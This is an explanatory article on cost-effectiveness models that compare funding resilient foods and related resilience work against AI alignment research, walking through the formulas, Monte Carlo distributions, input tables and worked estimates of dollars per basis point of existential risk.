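# Cost-effectiveness models that compare civilizational resilience with AI alignment research

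## What the models compare and how they count

Cost-effectiveness models of existential risk estimate how much a given sum of money would reduce the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Donors and researchers build them because nobody can run a controlled trial on such an outcome. Several groups have used them to compare resilience spending, which helps civilization withstand or recover from a catastrophe, with alignment research, the technical work of making advanced AI systems pursue intended goals. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) made what they describe as the first long-term comparison of this kind in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, and it favoured resilient foods. Other models' estimates of the cost of reducing risk by the same amount differ by orders of magnitude, so a good deal of the argument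 is about how to calculate them.

### What the money buys

Resilience spending covers resilient foods, ways to keep people fed and supplied if industry fails (for example, if a solar storm took down electricity), and biodefence against pandemics. Resilient foods can be produced with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. They are meant mainly for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Smoke from such a war could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world has roughly half a year of food stored.

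Companies are developing plants that grow single-cell protein, a meal made from microbes, to feed farmed fish. As one project, Denkenberger and colleagues propose working out in advance how to retrofit those plants to make food for people in an emergency. The donor pays for engineering studies and planning, while the fish-feed market pays for the plants.

Money spent on alignment research mostly pays for people's time. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) suggests judging other grants against MATS, a programme that trains promising researchers under experienced mentors. Its cost per person in the field is $70,000 to $150,000 a year. Older papers call alignment research "AGI safety", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human task at least as well as people can.

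### Which disasters count

A global catastrophe does serious damage worldwide, but humanity may recover from it. Existential risk is the probability of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse with no recovery or a dictatorship that never ends. A nuclear winter that starves billions is a global catastrophe. How much it adds to existential risk is a separate question, and researchers' estimates differ by large factors.

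*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages, with a layer of defence at each. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or blocking recovery. Resilience spending covers more than this last layer, since biodefence works partly at the response stage. If the total risk is the product of the layers' failure probabilities, halving any one of them halves the total risk, however large or small that probability was, as the EA Forum's *Defense in depth* entry points out. Food planning can therefore compete with efforts to prevent nuclear war, even though it doesn't change the probability of war.

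Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to abilities far beyond it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for a takeoff at the fast end, in which AI systems that do AI research speed up that research until years of advances arrive in months or less. They consider the evidence preliminary and mixed, but consistent with such an explosion.

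A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or AI system to overpower all others. How large the lead must be depends on the situation. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Takeoff speed matters because, as Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

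### Basis points, potential and margins

A basis point is 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. Lowering a 10% risk to 9.99% removes one basis point, and lowering it by a tenth, to 9%, removes a hundred. Some authors quote dollars per basis point, where lower is better, and others quote basis points per billion dollars, where higher is better. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the second measure. It cites surveys in which risk researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, or $100 million to $10 billion per basis point.

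A basis point of risk can refer to total risk or to yearly risk. Most people who have put a price on a basis point seem to have meant the total risk over this century, according to *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*, a review of such estimates. But NunoSempere also gave a price for cutting the yearly risk by a basis point for a whole century, which removes up to a hundred times as much risk in total.

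Denkenberger and colleagues use a different unit, the fraction of far-future potential gained per dollar, where far-future potential is the total value humanity could still achieve. At 10⁻¹² per dollar, $100 million produces a gain of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%, which is one basis point. So 10⁻¹² per dollar equals $100 million per basis point, and 10⁻¹¹ per dollar equals $10 million. The conversion treats a certain loss of 1% of humanity's potential as equivalent to a 1% chance of losing all of it. The two are equivalent if one cares only about expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability), but readers who think extinction is special may not accept this.

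A cost-effectiveness estimate also has to specify a level of spending. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the benefit of the next dollar, and average cost-effectiveness is the benefit per dollar of a whole programme. The two differ because a sensible programme does its cheapest and most useful work first. In the version of the resilient-food model that uses a survey of risk researchers (the survey model), the last dollar of a programme of about $100 million does roughly a fifth as much good as the average dollar. The alignment side of the comparison is research funded after the field has already received $3 billion.

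### The two formulas

Nearly everything in the later comparisons is an elaboration of two products. For resilience spending:

existential risk removed per dollar = yearly probability of the catastrophe × years of protection × existential loss if it happens × share of that loss prevented ÷ cost

R = p × T × L × m ÷ C

Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would destroy 10% of humanity's potential, and a $100 million programme would prevent a fifth of that loss for 20 years. The chance of the catastrophe in those 20 years is about 10%, so the expected loss is 1% of humanity's potential, and the programme saves 0.2%, or 20 basis points. That is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's potential per dollar, or $5 million per basis point.

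Multiplying the annual probability p by the number of years T closely approximates the chance of at least one catastrophe when the product is small. At 2% a year over 50 years, it gives 100%, but the true chance is about 64%.

For alignment research:

existential risk removed per dollar = probability of an AI existential catastrophe × share averted per added researcher ÷ cost per researcher

A = q × a ÷ c

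Suppose the probability of an AI existential catastrophe is 10%, and one more researcher, who costs $5 million over a career, lowers that probability by 1/20,000 of its value. That is a reduction of a twentieth of a basis point, at a cost of $100 million per basis point.

These inputs are invented, so the gap between the two answers means nothing. Changing one input can reverse the order. If the food catastrophe would destroy 0.1% of humanity's potential instead of 10%, resilience would cost $500 million per basis point instead of $5 million, and alignment research would be more cost-effective.

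The term L has no counterpart in the alignment formula because modellers define an AI existential catastrophe as one that ends or permanently cripples humanity's prospects, and so count the loss as total. Humanity might well recover from a sunlight-blocking catastrophe, so modellers have to estimate how often it would not. This estimate makes the resilience side more dependent on judgement than one would expect from its better-known physics. The alignment side also has an uncertain term, a, which is the effect of one more researcher on a problem nobody has solved.

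m and a are expected values, averaged over success, failure and harm. Clatterbuck breaks each into the probability that a project has any effect, the probability that the effect is good, and the size of the good or bad effect. a or m can therefore be small even for a programme that would remove many basis points if it worked, and negative if the chance of backfiring is high enough.

### Distributions, and why the mean runs high

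Nobody knows these inputs precisely, and the plausible range for some spans a factor of a thousand. Researchers therefore represent each input as a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo model. The computer draws one value for every input, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats the process. Denkenberger and colleagues used up to 32,000 draws. The results form a distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Comparing the two options' distributions also gives the probability that one beats the other. The paper's 84% confidence that the 100-millionth dollar on resilient foods beats alignment research is a probability of this kind.

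The interval covers only uncertainty about the inputs. If the formula omits something important, every draw omits it too, and Denkenberger and colleagues consider this kind of uncertainty about theory dominant.

Most of the models' inputs follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits quantities that cannot be negative and might plausibly be ten times larger or smaller than the best guess. Multiplying many independent positive quantities together also tends to produce it. Several of the probabilities follow beta distributions instead, which stay between 0 and 1.

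The mean of a lognormal distribution is higher than its median because the distribution is symmetric in ratios. A draw of ten times the median is as likely as a draw of one tenth of it, but the high draw is above the median by nine times the median, while the low draw is below it by only nine tenths of the median, so high draws raise the mean more than low draws reduce it.

One input to the alignment side of the model is the share of bad AI scenarios that the world would avert by doubling total work on alignment. This input has a lognormal distribution, with a 5th percentile of 0.1% and a 95th percentile of 10%. Its median is the geometric mean of those two values, the square root of 0.1 × 10, which is 1%. Its mean is about 3%, so using the median as the central estimate gives an answer almost three times lower than using the mean.

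The gap grows quickly with the width of the distribution. With σ for the standard deviation of the logarithm:

mean ÷ median = exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29

In Denkenberger and colleagues' results, the 95th percentile of cost-effectiveness for resilient foods is about 1,000 times the 5th in the survey model and about 30 times in the expert model, which is built on the judgements of one author, Anders Sandberg. For alignment research, the ratio is about 500. If these distributions were exactly lognormal, the mean for resilient foods would be about 9 times the median in the survey model and 1.7 times in the expert model, and the mean for alignment research would be about 6 times the median. A modeller who is less sure of the inputs can therefore get a higher mean without raising any central estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that a small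 chance of very high cost-effectiveness partly drives the survey model's mean.

The problem gets worse when the ratio is inverted to give dollars per unit of risk reduction. NunoSempere modelled the cost of reducing risk through technical AI safety research and got a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of $93.8 billion. The mean is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in a small number of draws, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. The same model gives a mean benefit of 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which inverts to about $7.4 million per basis point. For a donor who wants to remove as much expected risk as possible, the right procedure is to average the benefit per dollar first and then invert it, because a mean cost per basis point is close to useless when the benefit can be near zero.

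### When the value of the future cancels

Both formulas measure only the existential risk removed and put no value on the future that the money protects. This is fine for comparing the two options, because that value cancels out. If humanity's future is worth V, a dollar of resilience spending is worth R × V and a dollar of alignment research is worth A × V, so the ratio between them is R ÷ A.

Estimates of V, the value of the future, are too sensitive to assumptions to be reliable. Clatterbuck describes a model by her colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán in which the future is worth 110 million times more if risk falls sharply after the present dangerous period and value grows with the cube of time than if risk and value per period both stay constant. Denkenberger and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a finite ceiling on the value humanity can reach and using the same ceiling in both halves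 of their model.

V cancels only if it is the same on both sides. If well-aligned AI would go on to protect humanity from other dangers, a future in which people solved alignment is worth more than one in which they only survived a nuclear winter, and the ratio R ÷ A understates the case for alignment research.

V is also needed to calculate what a basis point is worth, as opposed to what it costs. NunoSempere attributes some confusion in the published figures to this difference. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point, apparently to set the threshold at which the spending would be a better use of money than global health work. A funder whose only aim is to lower existential risk should look for the cheapest basis points available, which may cost a tiny fraction of that.

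Counting present lives saved also stops the multiplier from cancelling, because the catastrophes would kill different numbers of people. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that an AI existential catastrophe would kill 9 billion people. Reducing that risk by one basis point would then save 900,000 expected lives, so $100 million per basis point is about $110 per life. Their interval for alignment research is $16 to $12,000 per life. For resilient foods, they give $0.20 to $400 per expected life, counting only sudden shortfalls of about 10% in world harvests. The $400 figure comes from *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food to address agricultural catastrophes globally* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2016).

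A 10% harvest shortfall may barely threaten humanity's long-term future, even though one estimate puts the expected deaths at 500 million. In the expert model, such a shortfall reduces humanity's far-future potential by only 0.03% on average. Because L is so small, the resilience formula assigns almost no value to protection against the shortfall, although this protection is among the cheapest ways to save present lives. A funder who cares about both present lives and the long-term future has to decide how many lives today a basis point is worth, which requires an estimate of V.

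## What a dollar of alignment research buys

The hardest term to estimate in the alignment formula is *a*, the share of AI risk that one more researcher removes. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then both at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, broke it into questions people might have a hunch about. Dewey's post *How much does work in AI safety help the world* presented the method as an online calculator for people thinking of joining the field. The user first estimates the existential risk from advanced AI, allowing for the safety work that will happen anyway. The user then guesses how many people will be working on safety by the time risky systems exist, and what share of the bad outcomes doubling the total work would prevent. Dividing that share by the number of people gives the average effect of adding one.

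Cotton-Barratt and Dewey expected the calculator's answer to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One commenter objected that people working on the problem now should count for more than those who join near the end, and the reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten. The calculator also leaves out when advanced AI arrives and what kind of system it is. The Global Priorities Project, whose website hosted the calculator, proposed a fuller model that would include both.

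Donors need to know how much risk is removed per dollar rather than per researcher. According to a forum thread, *Quant model for AI safety donations*, the Oxford Prioritisation Project estimated the cost of a researcher's whole career at $1.8 million, with a range of $1 million to $3 million. This cost includes administration and office space as well as salary. Denkenberger and colleagues adopted the Project's model but raised both the career cost, to $6 million, and the probability of catastrophe.

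### Working through the estimate

These are the inputs that Denkenberger and colleagues used.

| Input | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1: total existential risk over 100 years | 2.3% | 38% | 16% |
| Method 1: share of that risk due to AI | 6.4% | 58% | 26% |
| Method 2: existential risk from AI, estimated directly | 0.8% | 20% | 8% |
| Researchers in the field when risky AI arrives | 90 | 1,000 | 500 |
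| Share of bad scenarios averted by doubling the work | 0.1% | 10% | 3% |
| Eventual researchers per researcher added now | 0.75 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher's career | $3 million | $10 million | $6 million |

The first method gives a 4.2% probability of AI catastrophe (16% × 26%) and the second gives 8%. Denkenberger and colleagues give the first method two thirds of the weight because splitting the question in two forces more thought. The weighted average is about 5.4%.

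Doubling a field of 500 averts 3% of the bad scenarios, so each of the 500 extra researchers averts 0.006% of them on average. If returns are logarithmic (each doubling of the work achieves the same amount), the first researcher added averts about 1.4 times the average, or 0.0084%. Each person who joins also draws in others, eventually adding 2.3 researchers in total, which raises the figure to 0.019%. Multiplying by the 5.4% probability of a bad scenario gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000, or a tenth of a basis point, that one more researcher averts an existential catastrophe. At $6 million per career, that is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's potential per dollar, or $58 million per basis point.

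The published 90% interval is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or $5 billion to $10 million per basis point. If the distribution were lognormal, its median would be about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or $220 million per basis point. Although $58 million is a fair summary of the average inputs, the model would then imply that a basis point is more likely than not to cost over $200 million.

Multiplying the means also only approximates the mean of the full model, because the formula divides by the size of the field. A draw with very few researchers makes each added person look enormously productive. Denkenberger and colleagues use a normal distribution for field size, and one fitted to 90 and 1,000 puts about 2% of its weight below zero. A modeller therefore has to truncate the distribution, and the choice of cutoff affects the mean.

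Denkenberger and colleagues tested how sensitive their resilient-food results were to each input, but did not do the same for alignment research. The table suggests that the alignment result would be most sensitive to the doubling question, whose 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th. For every other input, the ratio is 25 or less. If the inputs are independent, this guess accounts for more than half of the variance in the logarithm of the result. At 0.1% per doubling, a basis point costs $1.7 billion, and at 10% it costs $17 million.

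The estimate also counts 2.3 eventual researchers but leaves out the pay of the additional ones, an omission that Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge is arguably optimistic. Counting $6 million for each of the 2.3 cancels the benefit of the spillover and raises the cost to about $130 million per basis point. A donor who expects others to pay the additional researchers might prefer the lower figure, but those others could have spent the money on something else.

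A new researcher may also displace someone. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 post by a university student, assumes that only 30% of a newcomer's contribution is additional, since somebody else might have filled the job. Replacing 2.3 with 0.3 would raise the price to about $440 million. But this worry applies more to someone choosing a career than to a donor. The student reports that applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people deployed in research is growing only 1.25-fold. If good applicants are waiting for jobs, a donor who funds another job does add a researcher.

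### Starting from the whole field

NunoSempere works from the top down, estimating how much existential risk the whole AI safety community has removed and dividing the community's total cost by that amount. He starts with the whole field because its impact is large enough to have an intuition about. The effect of a single researcher is the product of several small probabilities (that the research agenda is sound, that it matters, and that nobody else would have done it), and he finds the result too small to picture.

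His inputs are a risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%, a community of 300 to 10,000 people, a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and an average career so far of three to seven years. These give a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. As a check, the geometric midpoints of his ranges are 1,700 people working for 4.6 years at about $100,000 a year. That comes to $810 million for a midpoint risk reduction of 14 basis points, or $58 million per basis point.

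The agreement with the bottom-up figure is a fragile coincidence. The median of NunoSempere's own simulation is $26.7 million. He recommends beta distributions for probabilities, and one fitted to 0.01% and 2% has a median far enough above the geometric midpoint to account for most of the difference. Changing only the distribution fitted to the same two endpoints can therefore halve the estimated cost of a basis point.

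He published the estimate in July 2026 but wrote it a few years earlier. The low end of his range for the field's size relies on a 2022 count by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which found 100 to 800 full-time workers. He set the high end at 10,000 to allow for growth and for relevant research that goes by other names. His figure for risk reduction is not based on data. He was confident that the true figure was below 5% and chose 2% as a reasonable upper bound. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community had removed more risk than he assumed, with fewer people and much shorter careers, all of which would make each basis point of risk reduction cheaper. It also suspected that each person cost more.

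NunoSempere's method gives an average over past work, while a donor wants to know about the next dollar. Jordan Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022) also used an average, dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. Taylor added a correction after a commenter explained that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 have, so an added person is worth less than the average. NunoSempere's method is partly defensible because his example of what money can buy is MATS, whose selection and mentoring might make its researchers better than the average. If a few outstanding people do most of the work, as he and Taylor both think possible, a programme that finds them could beat the field's average even after returns have fallen.

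A less ambitious approach is to count what the money produces, such as research papers adjusted for quality, without estimating how much risk it removes. NunoSempere recommends this for comparing grants. It works well for choosing between two training programmes, but comparing a training programme with resilient foods still requires an estimate of how much risk a good paper removes.

### Bringing the inputs up to date

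About 600 people were working full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, according to a September 2025 count on the EA Forum, with the technical side growing at about 21% a year. The technical field has already passed the 500 people that Denkenberger and colleagues expected by the time risky systems arrive. Substituting 1,000 for 500 doubles the price to $115 million per basis point.

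But it would be wrong to update the headcount and leave the $6 million alone. At $150,000 a year, $6 million pays for 40 years of work. If risky systems arrive much sooner than that, the model charges the donor for decades of research that come too late to count. What matters is the product of the two inputs, as becomes clear when the formula is written out in full:

cost per basis point = 0.0001 × N × c × ln 2 ÷ (q × s × k)

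N is the number of researchers, c the cost of each, q the probability of catastrophe, s the share of bad scenarios averted by a doubling, and k the number of eventual researchers for each one added. The factor of 1.4 comes from dividing by ln 2, about 0.69. N × c is the amount the world will spend on alignment before risky systems exist. With 500 researchers at $6 million each, it is $3 billion, the margin at which Denkenberger and colleagues make their comparison.

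The 2025 count allows a new estimate of that sum. If the number of technical researchers keeps growing by 21% a year from 600, they will put in about 5,500 person-years from 2026 to 2030 and nearly 20,000 from 2026 to 2035. At NunoSempere's $70,000 to $150,000 a year, their work would cost $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion by 2030, or $1.4 billion to $3 billion by 2035. With everything else unchanged, a basis point would cost $7 million to $16 million with a 2030 deadline and $27 million to $57 million with a 2035 deadline.

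These figures are probably too low. They leave out work already done, and they would rise in proportion if the cost per person is higher, as SoGive suspects. The spillover also takes time, because someone hired in 2027 can't draw many others into the field by 2030. With k at 1 instead of 2.3, the 2030 range becomes $17 million to $36 million. Still, the old $3 billion figure has held up better than the old headcount. Denkenberger and colleagues put annual spending at about $10 million when they wrote, and 600 people at NunoSempere's rates cost $42 million to $90 million a year.

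### Why risk and tractability move together

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. The student's post cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with strong records on real-world questions) gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a probability of 0.38% and domain experts gave it 3%. It also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% and the mean was about 9%. The post's default was 0.75%, which the student attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of Samotsvety then pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, and the student warned readers that other numbers might be wrong too.

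In the Cotton-Barratt and Dewey formula, raising the risk estimate from 0.75% to 25% makes alignment research 33 times more valuable. This holds only if doubling the work still averts the same share of the bad scenarios. There is good reason to doubt that, because people who think catastrophe is very likely usually think alignment is very hard, in which case one more researcher makes little difference. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes people who put the chance of survival near 0% and expect that humanity would have to do better in several ways at once to raise it noticeably.

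Suppose alignment requires some unknown amount of work. Catastrophe happens if the field does less than that amount, so q is the probability that the requirement exceeds the work done. An extra researcher is most valuable when the outcome is in doubt, because they help only if the requirement lies just above what the field would have reached anyway. If alignment is easy, the field would have succeeded without them, and if it is extremely hard, the field fails even with them.

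The table below compares two assumptions. In the middle column, a doubling always averts 3% of the bad scenarios. In the right-hand column, a doubling always cuts the odds of catastrophe (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by 3.2%, a figure chosen so that the columns agree when the chance of catastrophe is 5.4%. The second assumption is only an illustration, but under it, work achieves little when the result is nearly certain.

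| Probability of AI catastrophe | Cost per basis point, fixed share averted | Cost per basis point, fixed cut in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $310 million | $300 million |
| 5.4% | $58 million | $58 million |
| 50% | $6 million | $12 million |
| 90% | $3.5 million | $32 million |
| 99% | $3.1 million | $290 million |

The choice of assumption hardly matters at low probabilities, but the prices differ by a factor of nine at 90% and by a factor of more than 90 at 99%. A pessimist who enters 99% but keeps the default 3% will get an extremely low price per basis point, which contradicts the reasons for their pessimism.

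The commenter on Taylor's post fairly counters that if doom is likely without any effort, the work has more risk to remove, and somebody who has no idea how hard the problem is should spread that potential reduction over many levels of effort. The commenter suggests that each doubling of effort might then remove 5% to 10% of the risk, rather than the model's 3%. So a high probability of catastrophe supports alignment research much more strongly when it comes from uncertainty about the difficulty than when it comes from confidence that the problem is close to hopeless.

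In the calculator, q is the risk that remains after all the expected work, so a modeller who doubles the expected number of researchers should also lower q.

### When AI systems do the research

All these estimates calculate the cost of alignment research per person working on it. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI* presents another online calculator, which treats progress on AI and progress on AI safety as independent. The post calls this assumption "vastly inaccurate" because advanced AI could speed up safety work, but it offers no simple way to include the effect.

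Under logarithmic returns, lowering the cost per researcher to account for automated research doesn't reduce the price of a basis point. If AI systems did alignment research at a tenth of the present cost, a donor's dollar would buy ten times as much work, but so would everybody else's. N in the formula, now counted in researcher-equivalents, would rise tenfold while c fell tenfold, so their product would stay at $3 billion. The price would even rise slightly, because the extra work would lower the risk. Ten times the work is 3.3 doublings, which at 3% each would avert about 10% of the bad scenarios and push the price from $58 million to about $64 million. Cheap automated research would be very good for the world, but it would make the next dollar slightly less useful.

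The result changes if automation is uneven. If people still have to check what the AI systems produce, checking becomes the scarce input, and the relevant cost is the cost of a result that somebody has good reason to trust. Automation also changes the value of earlier work. If AI systems later do a hundred times as much research, a year of human research in 2026 is a small part of the total, which counts against funding it. But if that year goes into finding out how to tell sound automated research from unsound, all the later research depends on it. The doubling question can't account for this because it treats all work as interchangeable.

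### Research that makes things worse

Every figure so far assumes that alignment research lowers risk, but some people think much of it has raised risk. A commenter on the student's post believes that past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. NunoSempere worries that warnings that AI will be powerful can attract people who want that power. He notes that the rationality community, the source of much early concern about AI, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted less scrupulous imitators. A commenter on Taylor's post adds that a visible safety field can give decision-makers a false sense of security, and that researchers may publish dangerous insights to advance their careers.

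Taylor answers that the harms would have to be very large to outweigh a non-trivial risk of extinction. But they only have to outweigh the reduction in risk that the research achieves, which is tiny in this model, where doubling the whole field lowers the probability of catastrophe from 5.4% to about 5.24%. If the larger field also sped up the development of dangerous systems enough to add 0.16 percentage points, the $3 billion would not have reduced the risk at all. The less tractable alignment is, the less acceleration it takes to cancel the benefit.

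NunoSempere offers three replies. A donor can choose work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, which studies what goes on inside AI systems, though he concedes that this does nothing about the attention problem. A donor can also accept some chance of harm and lower the estimate accordingly. Or the donor can conclude that the damage is done, since the world already knows that AI is powerful. The last reply is convincing about attention, but it doesn't address commercialisation, because research that makes a model more useful to customers still brings in money for the next one.

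The student suggested lowering the estimated benefit by assuming a 90% chance that doubling the field reduces risk by some amount and a 10% chance that it raises risk by the same amount. The net benefit is then 80% of the original, so the cost rises from $58 million to $72 million per basis point. With a 30% chance of harm the cost is $144 million, and at 50% the expected benefit is zero.

It is also uncertain whether faster AI development is bad on balance. A post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell applied a simple model to a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the most extreme risks. Faster progress might, for instance, leave less time for another catastrophe to happen first. The result depended heavily on parameters that are very hard to estimate, and different values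 would have reversed it.

Denkenberger and colleagues leave net harm out of their comparison, reasoning that either kind of spending could backfire and neither is obviously more likely to. But on the resilience side they deduct a few percent for moral hazard, the chance that a food backup makes nuclear war more likely or more intense. They make no such deduction for alignment research, where the critics have a much larger one in mind.

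## What resilient foods and backup for lost industry buy per dollar

Denkenberger and colleagues apply the resilience formula to two sizes of food catastrophe. In the larger, smoke or dust blocks the sun for years and agriculture collapses. A full-scale nuclear war is the most likely cause, but a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid could also cause it. In the smaller, world harvests suddenly fall by about 10%, perhaps because of a new crop disease, simultaneous bad weather in several growing regions, or a nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

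### Foods that need little sunlight

Resilient foods can be produced with much less sunlight than usual, or none. Single-cell protein comes from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. Factories can turn plant fibre into digestible sugar, and pulp mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to making it. Seaweed tolerates cold and dim light and needs no farmland or fresh water. Simple greenhouses in the tropics might keep ordinary crops growing in weaker sunlight. Denkenberger and colleagues think these foods could supply everyone's calories several times over, with enough vitamins and minerals.

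One cited estimate is that, without resilient foods, about 90% of the people who survived the war would die if the sun stayed blocked for five years, because half a year of stored food spread over that time would feed only one person in ten. The estimate assumes that trade continues at a single world price, with no further fighting, aid or migration. Storing five to ten years of food for everyone would avoid the problem but be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished now.

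The proposed programme therefore spends money on research, pilot plants and plans, and very little on food. It starts with the cheapest steps, such as preparing to use mass and social media after a catastrophe starts to tell national leaders that resilient foods exist.

### The inputs side by side

These are the inputs to the two versions of the model. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

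| Input | Survey range | Survey mean | Expert range | Expert mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million | $80 million | $10–100 million | $40 million |
| Years of protection | 5–50 | 20 | 30–150 | 75 |
| Full-scale nuclear war, chance per year | 0.006–2% | 0.6% | 0.02–1.5% | 0.5% |
| Far-future potential lost in that war | 1–90% | 42% | 5–10% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 3–90% | 30% | 10–50% | 20% |
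| 10% harvest shortfall, chance per year | 1–8% | 3% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.9% |
| Far-future potential lost in the shortfall | 0.03–40% | 13% | 0.001–0.1% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 2–70% | 30% | 10–70% | 30% |
| Deduction for moral hazard (war) | 1–10% | 4% | 0.1–1% | 0.4% |

The survey version takes its probability of war from a 2013 study by Barrett and colleagues of how the United States or Russia might launch an attack in the mistaken belief that it was under attack. Their estimate corresponds to a mean of about 2% a year. Denkenberger and colleagues then account for the 47 years without such a war since the current American warning system came into use around 1975, which lowers the mean to just under 0.8%. They reduce it to 0.6% by assuming further years without war over the life of the programme and trimming extreme values. The expert version starts from the 77 years without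 nuclear war since 1945 and arrives at 0.5%. Neither version includes a war involving China, and the survey version also leaves out deliberate first strikes, so both estimates are probably too low.

The $80 million cost comes from the 2016 paper on smaller harvest shortfalls. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that the same preparations would work for both sizes of catastrophe. They compare this cost with the $20 million to $50 million that one international crop-research centre spends each year, and with pilot plants for new chemical processes, which usually cost $1 million to $20 million each.

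The survey version uses a questionnaire to estimate the size of the losses and the share of them that the programme would prevent. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches resilient foods, sent it to 32 researchers of global catastrophic risk, and eight replied. Four of the eight were ALLFED affiliates, and two were authors of the paper. In each run, the model draws one of the eight answers at random instead of fitting a curve to them. Each respondent supplies about 4,000 of the 32,000 draws for a given input, and ALLFED affiliates supply half. If the model draws the loss and the share prevented independently, three runs in four use at least one affiliate's answer for the war.

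The questions were also leading. Respondents were asked for the "reduction" in humanity's potential and the "percent mitigation" from the programme, which presumes that the war does lasting harm and that the programme helps. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the low response rate, and expect the biases to favour resilient foods. The expert version avoids the questionnaire, but it's one person's judgement. The two versions' estimates differ most for the long-term loss from a 10% harvest shortfall (13% against 0.03%, a factor of more than 400). Their estimates of the loss from a nuclear war differ sixfold (42% against 7%).

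### Whether a food backup makes war worse

The deduction for moral hazard accounts for the possibility that leaders will build larger arsenals or fight more readily because they know about a food backup. Denkenberger and colleagues doubt that a leader deciding whether to launch would think much about hunger in other countries. An effect on arsenal size is more plausible, because Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies predicting nuclear winter were one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal.

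They estimate the effect from that history. Nuclear winter raised the expected death toll of a war from hundreds of millions to billions, roughly a tenfold increase. Arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which cut their potential damage by perhaps 10%, since the last warheads have the least valuable targets. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, which they use as a 1% deduction. The survey version uses 4% to allow for error, and the expert version uses 0.4% because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

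This probably understates the effect. If people believed that resilient foods would bring the death toll back down to hundreds of millions, the same history suggests that the whole 10% reduction in damage might disappear. If the expected long-term loss then rose by 10%, a programme that prevents 30% of the loss would leave 77% of the original loss (1.1 × 0.7) instead of 70%, so it would lose nearly a quarter of its benefit. A programme that prevents 20%, as in the expert version, would lose 40% of its benefit.

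Moral hazard would have to be much greater for the backup to leave the world worse off in the long term, increasing the expected loss from war by 43% in the survey version or 25% in the expert version. Moral hazard is therefore a reason to lower the estimate substantially, but a weak reason to think that the programme does net harm. However, if the backup made war more likely, it would also increase expected deaths from blast and fire, which resilient foods can't prevent.

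### Two estimates by hand

Multiplying the mean inputs for nuclear war alone gives:

survey: 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30% ÷ $80 million = 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, or about $530,000 per basis point

expert: 0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20% ÷ $40 million = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per dollar, or about $760,000 per basis point

The two answers are close because large disagreements offset each other. Sandberg expects a nuclear war to destroy a sixth as much of humanity's potential as the survey respondents expect, but he also expects the preparations to last nearly four times as long and cost half as much. If he had assumed that the preparations last 20 years instead of 75, a basis point would cost $2.9 million, still far below the $58 million that the average inputs give for alignment research.

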